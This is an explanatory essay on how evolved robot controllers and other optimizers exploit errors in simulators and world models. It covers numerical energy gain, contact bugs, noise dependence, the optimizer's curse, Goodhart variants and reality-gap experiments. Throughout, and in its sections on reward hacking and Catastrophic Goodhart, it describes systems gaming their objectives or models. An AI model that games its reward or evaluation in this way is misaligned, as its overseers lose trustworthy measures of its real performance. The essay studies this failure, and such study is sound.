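# What simulator exploitation in evolutionary robotics shows about optimizing against imperfect world models

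## What does it mean to exploit a model of the world?

In evolutionary robotics, a search process modeled on natural selection, rather than an engineer, works out how a robot should behave and sometimes what shape it should have. Some of these robots exist only in simulation, and others become physical machines. Getting a robot that evolved in simulation to work in the physical world is hard, partly because simulators are inaccurate. A search for high scores makes this worse, because it tends to find the inaccuracies and exploit them.

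That difficulty may not be limited to robots. Many AI systems also learn or are tested against a model that stands in for the world. To ask whether the robot experiments are a fair precedent for those systems, we first need to define some terms.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, usually random. It gives each candidate a score, called its fitness, and copies the better candidates more often than the worse ones (selection). It makes small random changes to the copies (mutation), often mixes parts of two parents (crossover), and scores the new population. The loop repeats until the scores are good enough or the experimenter runs out of time.

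Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran this loop entirely on a physical robot. The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled disc 55 mm across with eight infrared proximity sensors. Its controller, the rule that turns what a robot senses into actions, was a tiny neural network with eight sensor inputs and two motor outputs. A list of numbers fixed the strength of every connection, and that list served as the controller's chromosome. The program loaded 80 such lists into the robot one after another and let each of them drive it around a narrow corridor for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds. At every step it computed

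Φ = V (1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

where V is the average wheel speed, Δv is the difference between the speeds of the two wheels, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A controller therefore scores well by going fast, going straight and keeping away from walls. By about the 50th generation the best controllers drove smoothly around the corridor and never bumped into anything.

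Nobody specified how the network should steer. Selection depends only on a controller's score at the end of the trial, regardless of how the controller reached it.

Evolving controllers on a real robot is slow. Testing eighty controllers for 24 seconds each, with five seconds of random wheel motion between trials, takes about 39 minutes per generation. Evolving a robot to avoid walls took 65 hours over a hundred generations. Jakobi (1997) cited that figure in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* and doubted that the approach could scale to behaviors that need thousands or millions of generations. Batteries also run flat, someone or something has to return the robot to its starting point, and robots break when untrained controllers keep driving them into things.

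Simulation removes most of this. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved obstacle avoidance for the same model of robot in software. One run took 1,000 fitness evaluations, each made of two twenty-second trials, and finished in about 40 minutes on a single workstation. On the physical robot, the driving alone would have taken eleven hours. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, observed that most experiments in the field still happened in simulation and saw no sign that this would change within a few years.

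### Two worlds, two scores

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, has a convenient notation for describing the problem. The notation below follows *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper on this failure.

At each moment the world is in some state s, and the robot or agent takes an action a. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks actions given states; it is the same thing roboticists call a controller. A reward function R(s, a) pays out a number at each step. A transition model T gives the probability of each possible next state after each action, so T is where the physics lives. The expected return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

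J_T(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁ and so on, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Fitness is an estimate of J. Floreano and Mondada averaged Φ over the steps of a trial instead of discounting later steps, but the idea is the same.

Let T stand for the true dynamics of the world and T̂ ("T-hat") for a model of them. A policy π then has two scores, J_T(π) in reality and J_T̂(π) in the model. The designer cares about J_T, but an optimizer that works in simulation, whether evolution, reinforcement learning or a planner, has access only to J_T̂.

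T̂ can take several quite different forms. It can be a hand-written simulator, like the one Jakobi and colleagues built for the Khepera robot. That simulator advanced in steps of a tenth of a second and computed each infrared reading by casting ten rays from the sensor and plugging their lengths into a formula, with constants fitted to measurements from the real robot. It left out the height of objects, which its builders judged unimportant. T̂ can also be a neural network that has learned from recorded data to predict the next state. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis use the word "simulator", in quotation marks, for a dynamics model that they had learned from scratch. Or T̂ can be a formal description, meaning a set of equations or probability statements from which a verifier tries to prove that a system will stay safe. In each case, someone uses T̂ to predict what would follow from an action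 and acts on the prediction.

Simulators, learned networks and formal descriptions can all be wrong for the same reasons. Jakobi argued that simulators model only a finite set of the world's features, and model even those inaccurately. His argument also applies to models that nobody coded by hand, since a network has finite capacity and learns from finite data. A formal description likewise covers only what its writers thought to include.

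Model exploitation is scoring well on J_T̂ by relying on something T̂ gets wrong. The formal definition, given later, compares how T and T̂ rank pairs of policies. Exploitation can happen without an adversary, because the optimizer keeps whatever scores well.

### The creatures that fell over

Not every absurd high score is model exploitation. The best-known example of an evolved cheat is in fact something else.

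In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a physics simulator, with their bodies and control networks evolving together. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when he first selected for movement over land. Fitness was a creature's average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or perhaps something snake-like, but evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, turning their initial height into speed. Some also somersaulted to keep moving.

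The simulator modelled the tower's fall correctly. A real wooden tower of the same shape would topple and cover ground at much the same speed. The fault was in the objective, because Sims wanted walking but rewarded average ground velocity. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well by satisfying the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend, even where the model of the world is right. A more accurate simulator would not have helped. Sims instead changed the trial, giving each body time to collapse and settle before its movement counted.

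Rewriting an objective can open another loophole. Peter Krcah, working later on a different simulation platform, bred creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall static towers, which reached a great height without moving. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The new winners were long poles with a heavy head, which kicked their foot free and somersaulted, swinging the foot high as the head went down. Again, neither strategy obviously requires errors in the simulated physics.

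A wrong objective and a wrong model need different repairs, and a designer can tell them apart by asking whether the behavior would earn the same score in the real world. If it would, and the designer is still unhappy, the objective is wrong. If the score would collapse because it depended on something that works only in the simulator, the model is wrong. Sims's falling towers would earn the same score, so the fault was in the objective. His early swimmers twitched small body parts to gain energy from errors in the simulator's arithmetic, so the fault was in the model.

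The second condition in that test is needed because every simulator is slightly inaccurate, so nearly every controller scores somewhat differently on the real robot. A modest drop reflects only that inaccuracy. Jakobi went further and did not compare scores at all. He counted a controller as having transferred to reality if it reliably did its job there, even if it did so differently. He compared this to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where being a meter off makes no difference. This standard is sensible for someone who wants a working robot, but it is less useful for diagnosing failures, because a falling tower and a twitching swimmer both fail to do the job.

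The test has an immediate answer when evolution runs on the physical robot, because there is no T̂ to exploit and any loophole must be in the objective. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada dropped the term for straight motion from their fitness function, leaving only speed and distance from walls. They pointed out that a robot could then score reasonably well by spinning on the spot in open space. Their robots instead evolved to drive across the arena and back to a charging area, which extended their lives and so raised their scores, but the loophole existed even without a simulator.

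The test also classifies some cases differently than practitioners have. Lehman and colleagues separate "misspecified fitness functions" from "unintended debugging", in which evolution exposes a bug. Their first category includes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon that ended with every atom at the same point in space. Real carbon would not have low energy in that arrangement, so by the test this is model exploitation. Their second category includes an evolved player of the Atari game Q*bert, which found a bug that let it accumulate points without ever leaving the first level. The game was the world in which the player had to perform, and the points were real, so this is reward hacking. The bug was part of T itself, and model exploitation requires a difference between T and T̂.

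The notation shows why the two failures are so easy to confuse. Expected return can also be written as a sum over all states and actions:

J_T(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F_T(s, a)

where F_T(s, a) is how often, with discounting, policy π ends up taking action a in state s when the world follows T. The reward function supplies one factor and the dynamics supply the other. An error in either can put the wrong policy on top, and the total alone does not reveal which factor was to blame.

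*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the relation exact and shows that it holds in only one direction. Whenever T and T̂ rank two policies differently, one can construct a faulty reward function that produces the same difference in ranking under the true dynamics. The reverse does not hold. Suppose one reward function rewards only pressing a left button, and another rewards only pressing a right button. They rank "always press left" and "always press right" in opposite orders. No error in the transition model could reproduce that difference, because the reward never depends on where a press leads.

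### One failure, several names

Roboticists worried about inaccurate simulators before they used the word "exploit". In 1992 Rodney Brooks, in a passage that Jakobi and colleagues quote, called it a near certainty that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". He reasoned that sensing and movement are hard to simulate. This complaint is about simulators, and it would apply equally to a program written by hand.

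Jakobi and colleagues used "reality gap" in the title of their 1995 paper, and the term stuck. It means the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the robot. They also went beyond Brooks by noticing that unrealistic noise levels opened up whole classes of behavior that scored highly in simulation but were bound to fail in reality, and that evolution took advantage of them. The search process was making use of the gap. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis later treated this as routine, remarking that evolution "like other optimization algorithms" pushes simulators to their limits and over-exploits their bugs.

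Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the same problem with learned models. They used "model bias" to describe a policy's tendency to inherit the errors of a learned model when training treats that model as accurate. "Model exploitation" is a more pointed term, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits to papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. It cites the 1995 robot paper for the phenomenon itself, so at least some people in reinforcement learning think evolutionary roboticists noticed the problem first.

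AI safety researchers took more interest in the misspecified fitness functions than in the exploited simulators. Lehman and colleagues also connect their stories to AI safety mainly through the misspecified fitness functions, as concrete examples of reward hacking. They draw a more practical lesson from the exploited simulators, that researchers should look at what their simulated solutions are actually doing. Their collection can establish that such things happen in many different laboratories, but not how often, because they chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection.

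Sharing a name, or even a formula, with other cases of exploitation does not make the robots a precedent for them. The early simulators were small programs, and the search that exploited them was little more than random variation and selection. Exploitation may have been a result of these crude tools, in which case it should fade as T̂ improves. Or it may happen whenever an optimizer maximizes J_T̂ while people care about J_T. In that case it should persist at any accuracy people can achieve, and a stronger optimizer might make it worse. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three physics engines over the years and reported that none brought a notable gain in accuracy and all had reality gap problems. This is some evidence against the first explanation, though it comes from one research group working with walking and crawling robots.

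## What did evolved controllers exploit in their simulators?

Most known cases of evolved controllers exploiting simulator errors involve arithmetic, collisions or noise. The arithmetic and collision cases come mainly from simulated creatures that nobody built, so the claim that their behavior would fail in reality is an inference from physics. The noise cases come from an experiment whose final stage used a real robot.

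### Energy from arithmetic

A physics simulator cannot follow motion continuously. It works out the forces at one instant, treats them as constant for a short interval called the time step, moves everything accordingly, and starts again. The simplest way to do this is the Euler method:

new position = old position + h × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

where h is the length of the time step.

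Karl Sims at first used a simple Euler method to simulate his swimming creatures. According to a paper by Lehman, Sims and colleagues, the method worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows where such energy can come from. Suppose the weight has mass 1, sits at distance x from its resting point and moves at velocity v. The spring accelerates it back by −ω²x, where a larger ω means faster swinging. Its energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), which should never change. One Euler step gives

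x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

When these go into the formula for energy, the cross terms cancel and leave

E′ = (1 + h²ω²) E

The weight gains energy at every step although nothing is pushing it. With a time step of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4% more energy per second, which a little drag would absorb. A weight that swings ten times per second has about fifty times its starting energy after one second.

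This would explain why the creatures twitched, and why they twitched small parts. A given force accelerates a light part more, so a light part can reverse direction more often. Drag from the water could also have contributed. In an Euler step, drag changes a part's velocity from v to (1 − hc/m)v, where c is the strength of the drag and m is the part's mass. If the part is so light that hc/m exceeds 2, drag reverses its direction and increases its speed. Lehman and colleagues do not say which force added the energy.

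Halving the time step roughly halves the rate of this growth but doubles the computation, which matters when a program tests hundreds of bodies per generation. Sims eventually switched to a method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step accordingly.

Taylor and Massey met the same trade-off when they rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial physics engine in 1999 and 2000, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. They generally used a time step of 0.05 seconds, and some creatures evolved movements too forceful for a step of that length. Numerical errors then accumulated until the body exploded and its parts flew off in random directions. Fitness depended on movement, so an exploding body might have scored very well. To prevent this, Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and stopped the trial of any creature that caused too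 many or had visibly blown apart. They had similar trouble with other engines and thought evolution would "almost inevitably" run into such weaknesses.

Arithmetic can also fail because a number becomes too large for the computer to store. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The software varied the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and a good solution had to stop the plane quickly without straining the plane, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked with so much force that the number representing it overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain.

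### Faulty contacts

Simulated objects move in jumps, so two of them may already overlap by the time the program checks for contact, whereas real objects would have stopped when they touched. The program then has to push them apart.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the simulator that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. In reality, two parts of one body push on each other equally and in opposite directions, so the forces cancel and give the body as a whole no upward momentum. An animal has to push against the ground to jump.

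*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) evolved soft robots with bodies made of small cubes, usually inside a grid ten cubes on a side. Some cubes swelled and shrank by 20% like muscle, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. Fitness was normally the distance the robot's center of mass moved over ten cycles of swelling and shrinking.

To save computation, the simulator adjusted its time step to each robot's body. It used finer steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and coarser steps for bodies with few. Lehman and colleagues report that some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time step so long that their lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upward, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

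A longer time step can let a simulated cell gain more energy from hitting the floor. As a simplification, suppose the floor pushes back like a spring of stiffness k. A real object compresses a spring gradually and slows down as the spring stores energy. With a time step of h, a simulated cell falling at speed u can be just above the floor at one step and as much as uh below it at the next, without having slowed. The spring then holds up to ½k(uh)² of energy that the simulation has added from nowhere. Doubling the time step quadruples that maximum.

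In this case the robot's body determined how accurately the simulator simulated it, so selecting for distance also selected for bodies that it simulated less accurately. The researchers responded by adding damping where robots touched the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator calculated its time step.

Contact bugs also occur in newer simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection of anecdotes, describes reinforcement learning agents that pushed ramps through the walls of a simulated hide-and-seek arena.

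Some contact errors, though, give evolution little to exploit. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, simulated the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, in a physics engine that added a margin of about 1 mm around cylinders. On wheels with a 20 mm radius, that margin makes the robot 5% too fast. Montes-Gonzalez compensated by shrinking the simulated wheels before evolution began, and checked that halving the time step barely changed the robot's speed. Had the margin stayed, it would have sped up every controller by about the same proportion and probably changed little about which ones reproduced, whereas the bug in Sims's collision code favored only the creatures that triggered it.

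### The wrong amount of noise

Jakobi and colleagues measured the noise in a physical Khepera robot, meaning the random variation in its sensor readings and wheel movements. They then evolved controllers in simulation with no noise, with the measured amount and with double that amount, and ran them on the real robot.

There were two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover ground in a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. Its fitness rose with speed and fell if its turns to one side outweighed its turns to the other. In the other task, it had to approach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena, and fitness fell with the squares of its distances from the lamp. Each combination of task and noise level got five evolutionary runs, which makes thirty in all. The authors then marked each resulting controller out of 10 for the quality of its behavior in simulation,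 and again for how closely its behavior on the real robot corresponded to that. The averages were:

| Task | Noise in simulation | Quality in simulation | Correspondence with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | Measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
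| Light seeking | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Correspondence was best in both tasks when the simulated noise matched the real noise, but each condition had only five runs. If noise made no difference, randomly reshuffling the ten marks from the noiseless and measured-noise runs would produce a lead this large about one time in 16 for obstacle avoidance and one in 14 for light seeking. Getting both leads by luck is much less likely. But the marks were subjective, and the people who gave them had set out to test the claim that realistic noise helps and describe no blinding. They thought objective scoring might be possible but could not see what it would look like.

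Most of the mismatches were mild. Twenty-four of the thirty controllers scored 6 or more for correspondence, including all ten that had evolved with measured noise. Controllers evolved in a noiseless simulator generally moved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, and those evolved in a very noisy one moved less erratically. An inaccurate simulator would produce differences like these even if evolution had not exploited its errors.

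Two controllers went further, and Jakobi and colleagues worked out why. One, evolved to avoid obstacles in a simulation without noise, always turned through exactly ninety degrees, which took it around the room indefinitely and earned a good fitness score. Its neural network was blind on one side, but this did no harm as long as every lap was the same. On the real robot no two turns were quite alike, so it never settled into a steady circuit and hit objects. Jakobi and colleagues still gave it 5 out of 10 for correspondence between simulation and reality, because its path was broadly similar in both. A controller can evidently match its simulated behavior fairly well and still lose the feature that made the behavior work, which in this case was the repeatable circuit.

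The fitness function was meant to discourage turning in only one direction. Four of the five noiseless runs still produced robots that turned or looped one way, compared with one of the five runs at the measured noise level.

The other controller evolved to seek light in a simulation with doubled noise. It used two light sensors, one on each side, and each drove the opposite wheel. This normally steers a robot toward a lamp, because the sensor nearer the light speeds up the far wheel. But when the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were barely lit. The network sorted readings into bands, and at realistic noise levels the two readings were never both high enough to drive the wheels forward together. In the noisy simulation, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings up a band, and the robot advanced.

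Doubling the noise can greatly increase how often both sensors reach the next band together. Suppose each reading must rise by two standard deviations of the real noise to reach that band, and the two sensors fluctuate independently. Both will reach it together about once in 1,900 readings. If the noise doubles, the same rise is only one standard deviation, and both will reach it about once in 40.

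In simulation, this controller was a nearly optimal light seeker. On the Khepera, it jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp, and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its correspondence score of 2 was the lowest in the experiment. Roboticists later added noise to simulators to protect against the simulators' errors, but the noise is also part of the model, and evolved controllers can come to depend on it.

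### How the exploits arose

These exploits required no intent or knowledge of the simulator. Sims's creatures could sense their own joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light, but they had no access to the code that moved them. The twitching swimmers plausibly began with a random mutation that made some small part move slightly faster. The creature would have swum a little farther, so the algorithm would have made more copies of it, and some of those copies would have had mutations that sped up the twitch again. In the spring calculation, the energy gained per step rises with the square of the swinging rate, so each increase adds more energy than the last. The self-colliding jumpers may have begun even more simply, with a body that happened to hit itself in the right place.

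The researchers usually did not know about these bugs beforehand, and Lehman and colleagues remark that this makes such exploits surprising almost by definition. Feldt grew suspicious only because the results were too good too soon, and suspected the physics simulator after nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm. Ordinary testing might well have missed these faults, given that the Euler method had worked for typical motion. From experience, Taylor and Massey assumed that some movement would break their engine, but they still could not predict which one. Sims kept some of the failures as outtakes, and the video about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), includes "bloopers" in which the creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

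### How common were they?

The 2018 collection and its sequel cannot show how often evolved controllers exploit their simulators, because neither counts the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The 2018 collection is a selection of favorites, and Dharna and colleagues curated the 26 accounts in the sequel, 16 of which were firsthand reports from scientists that had not been documented before.

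Published papers have the opposite bias, because they tend to leave exploits out. In 2013, Cheney and colleagues reported 35 runs for each version of their experiment but didn't mention the vibrating robots, which appeared in print only in the 2018 collection. Lehman and colleagues explain that papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and that reviewers often punish authors who don't. Researchers fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the rerun. The true rate of exploitation could therefore be much higher than the papers suggest, or much lower than the anecdotes suggest.

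Real-world failures are limited evidence of exploitation, because a failed robot may have exploited the simulator or may simply have suffered from its inaccuracy. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), AI agents rather than evolution designed the robots, and none of the 15 that passed in a simulator built from public parts data crossed the real obstacle course in 44 tries. But that simulator assumed that a friction pin could hold more than five times the load it really could, an error that would have misled a human engineer too.

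Of the cases here, the 1995 Khepera study comes closest to a controlled test of evolved controllers, apart from later transfer experiments on a four-legged robot. It identified exploitation clearly in two of thirty controllers, but that is a poor basis for estimating a general rate. The robot was small, with very accurate motors, and both tasks were simple. Jakobi and colleagues thought the robot was probably far easier to simulate accurately than many others.

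## Does harder optimization make exploitation worse?

A search that tries more controllers has more chances of finding one whose simulated score is too high. Under simple assumptions, harder optimization therefore always widens the gap between simulated and real scores. It can also make the real robot perform worse, depending on the simulator's errors, and it did so in at least one experiment with real robots.

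### The winner's error

A controller's simulated score is its real score plus an error:

J_T̂(π) = J_T(π) + e(π)

The error e(π) is positive when a controller scores higher in the simulator than in reality. An optimizer can measure only the sum of the real score and this error, so the controller with the highest sum tends to have both a high real score and a high error.

The effect is easiest to see when every candidate is equally good in reality, so that only the simulator's errors determine the winner. Suppose these errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The simulator is right on average, but the winner is the candidate whose score it overestimates most. That overestimate averages about 1.5σ with 10 candidates, 3.2σ with 1,000 and 4.9σ with a million. When the number of candidates n is large, it grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n). This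 growth is slow, since going from 10 candidates to a million only triples the error.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis, where a company might rank projects by their estimated profit. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, but the one with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85σ on average. Each estimate is unbiased, so the bias comes from picking the highest.

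Running more trials in the simulator does not help, because they average out lucky starting positions but not a wrong friction value, which is the same in every trial.

### When candidates differ in real quality

Candidates usually differ in real quality. Suppose real scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, and a controller's error is independent of its quality. Then, on average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, and the rest is error. That fraction stays the same however many candidates the search tries. If τ and σ are both 1, the best-looking of 10 candidates looks 2.2 better than average and is really 1.1 better, while the best-looking of a million looks 6.9 better and is really 3.4 better.

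On these assumptions, searching harder makes the simulated score a less accurate forecast but still finds better robots, so it makes sense to keep searching if the only goal is to find the best one. With ten candidates, the disappointment is 1.1, compared with 1.5 when all the candidates were equally good, because the candidates now differ in quality. Smith and Winkler reported the same pattern, and it still held after they corrected their figures in 2007.

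That favorable result depends on the errors being normally distributed and unrelated to quality. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified the ways a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. They called the case above "regressional". In the "extremal" case, optimization pushes the measure to values so unusual that its ordinary relation to the goal no longer holds.

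Whether harder optimization makes exploitation worse depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. Suppose again that τ and σ are 1, and that a candidate scores 10. If errors are normal, the chance of an error of 10 or more is about one in 10²³. The chance that real quality and error both reach 5 is far higher, at about one in 12 trillion, so almost any candidate that scores 10 is also very good in reality. Now suppose errors have a heavy tail, such that the chance of one larger than x is 1/x³. One candidate in a thousand then has an error above 10, while only one in 3.5 million has a real quality of even 5. Almost every candidate that scores 10 will therefore be unremarkable in reality.

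*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results of both kinds for language models trained on a learned reward, with a penalty that limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. When error and true value are independent and both have light tails, loosening the penalty lets true value rise without limit. When the error has a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed. The paper studies errors in the reward, but the same reasoning applies to errors in a world model, because both kinds add an error to a true value.

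Robot scores usually have a ceiling, so a simulator's errors can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. But bounded errors can be just as harmful if they depend on what the controller does. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a simulated score of 10, and that such candidates are average on the real robot because they exploit the bug instead of doing the task. All other errors are normally distributed, as before.

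| Candidates tried | Winner's real value, without the bug | Winner's real value, with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

A weak search almost never finds the bug and gets most of the simulator's benefit, while a strong search is certain to find it and ends up with a controller no better than one picked at random.

These numbers are only a rough guide to evolution, because it doesn't sample at random. Most of its candidates are slightly altered copies of earlier winners, so a million of them vary far less than a million independent draws. But evolution only has to find a weak way of exploiting a bug once and can then strengthen it, as probably happened with Sims's twitching swimmers.

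### Longer searches, tested on real robots

Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, directly tested whether more search can hurt. A swarm of twenty e-puck robots had to gather on either of two black patches on an arena floor. The score was the share of the swarm standing on the more crowded patch after four minutes. Every robot ran a copy of the same neural network, and EvoStick, a plain evolutionary algorithm, tuned its 50 parameters in simulation. Each iteration tested 100 networks, ten times apiece.

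Birattari and colleagues ran EvoStick 30 times for 256 iterations each and saved the best network after iterations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested every saved network once in simulation and once on the real swarm. Between iterations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell in reality. Both changes were statistically significant, but the tests were one-sided, which makes it easier for a change in the predicted direction to reach significance.

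Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because more search would then always raise real quality on average. The errors EvoStick found must have had some structure, as in the rare-bug example. Birattari and colleagues named the effect "overdesign", after the overfitting that happens when a network trains too long on the same examples. They called the result preliminary because it covers one method and one task.

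van Diggelen (2025), in *Robots Need Some Education*, followed the gap through evolution in more detail, using six walking and crawling robots built from the same set of modules. For each body, van Diggelen and colleagues ran evolution 31 times in simulation, at 6,000 controllers per run, and scored each controller by its speed over 30 seconds. At every tenth generation they took the best controller from each of the 31 runs, picked the median one of those, and tried it three times on the physical robot. They expected the gap between simulated and real speed to grow.

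The gap grew in all six bodies, but not by much and not steadily. The fitted lines rise by between 0.001 and 0.011 cm/s per generation and account for 0.3% to 56% of the variation. If the gap were equally likely to rise or fall, all six lines would rise about once in 64 times. With only ten points per body, just two of the lines (Salamander and Stingray) would pass a standard significance test on their own. The choice of body mattered more, as the average gap was about 1 cm/s for the two robots that walked on four legs and about 2 cm/s for the rest.

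A growing gap in cm/s is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a robot that always reached half its simulated speed would show one too as evolution raised the simulated speed. The change in real speed is better evidence. In three bodies, real speed kept up with the simulation at first, then fell behind around the 50th generation. In two others, improvements in simulation seemed to make no difference to the real robot. The extra search may have been wasted in those bodies, but there is no clear sign that it did harm.

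Selection should also make the best of 31 controllers lose more performance outside the simulator than the median one. van Diggelen and colleagues tested the best controller for each body and found that it did not seem to lose more than the median ones. They took this as a sign that overfitting was not the source of the gap, although elsewhere in the same chapter they blame overfitting for the gap's later growth. Six controllers are a small sample for settling the question. The result could also mean that most of the runs had found the same fault in the simulator. Two of the bodies moved by sliding along the ground, in a way that depended on how the simulator handled contact. If the median controller also slides, it will lose about as much as the best one.

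### Changing the simulator

If search fits controllers to one simulator's particular errors, those controllers should perform worse in any other simulator, even one that is no more realistic. Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, tested this entirely in simulation. They designed swarm controllers on one simulation model and evaluated them on another, which they called a pseudo-reality. Scores dropped, and the ranking could also reverse, so that the controller that scored higher on the design model scored lower on the pseudo-reality. Such a reversal is a value inversion, in which two policies rank in opposite orders under two models of the world.

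The longer version, Ligot and Birattari's *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, compared EvoStick with two more restricted methods on a foraging task and a gathering task. One was Chocolate, which assembles controllers from ready-made parts. Ligot and Birattari could rule out the usual explanation for such performance drops, that reality is more complex than simulation, because performance also dropped when the second model was no more complex than the first.

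However, they had chosen the second model by trial and error because it reproduced what had happened on real robots, so EvoStick's poor performance on it is not very surprising. They therefore repeated the evaluation on many models sampled at random from around the original one, and found the drop there too.

In a larger study, *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 tasks, along with each controller's score on real e-pucks. The simulator used for the design correctly predicted which of two controllers would do better in reality for 47% of 43,520 pairs, slightly worse than chance. The pseudo-reality they had picked earlier gave the correct prediction 54% of the time.

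The simulator could still be useful. Most of the controllers in the collection came from an automatic search that used this same simulator, so they had already scored well in it, and the remaining differences between their scores may be mostly error. The simulator would probably be much better at telling a good controller from a random one, which is what a search needs early on.

Perhaps the pseudo-reality did better because it was simply the more accurate simulator. Ligot and Birattari checked this by designing new controllers on each of the two models, 80 in all, and running them on the real swarm. The drop from simulated to real score hardly depended on the model:

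| Design method | Drop when designed on the original model | Drop when designed on the pseudo-reality |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |

One simulator can evidently evaluate controllers evolved elsewhere more accurately than another, yet lose that advantage once evolution optimizes against it. This is hard to explain if the drop comes only from one model's inaccuracy, but it is expected if the search was finding errors in whichever model it used.

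### Flexible and restricted controllers

The same table shows a large difference between design methods. EvoStick can set the weights of its network to any value within a range, so the network can produce a huge variety of behaviors. Chocolate can only combine and tune six ready-made behaviors, such as exploring, stopping or moving toward a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor.

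*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) reports the fullest comparison on real robots. The study compared Chocolate with nine methods that evolve neural networks, including EvoStick and several much more sophisticated algorithms. The baseline was a random walk, in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn for a random time. The robots, a swarm of twenty e-pucks, were tested on five tasks. Every design method had the same simulator and budget of 200,000 simulation runs, and produced ten controllers for each task.

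In simulation, all nine neural network methods clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, or sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk, and the small differences seen among them in simulation disappeared.

Hasselmann and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between bias and variance in machine learning. A rigid model makes errors because it cannot represent the right answer (bias), while a flexible one can represent it but also fits accidental patterns in its training data (variance). Here the simulator takes the place of the training data, so a flexible controller can adapt to features that exist only in simulation. Controllers built from Chocolate's limited set of parts mostly can't produce behaviors that depend on those features.

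The random walk partly supports this explanation. It scored about the same in simulation and in reality, which Hasselmann and colleagues take to show that the simulator is reasonably faithful and that the drop comes from optimization. But a random walk barely uses its sensors and doesn't depend on reaching an exact position, so a simulator could be quite inaccurate without changing its score.

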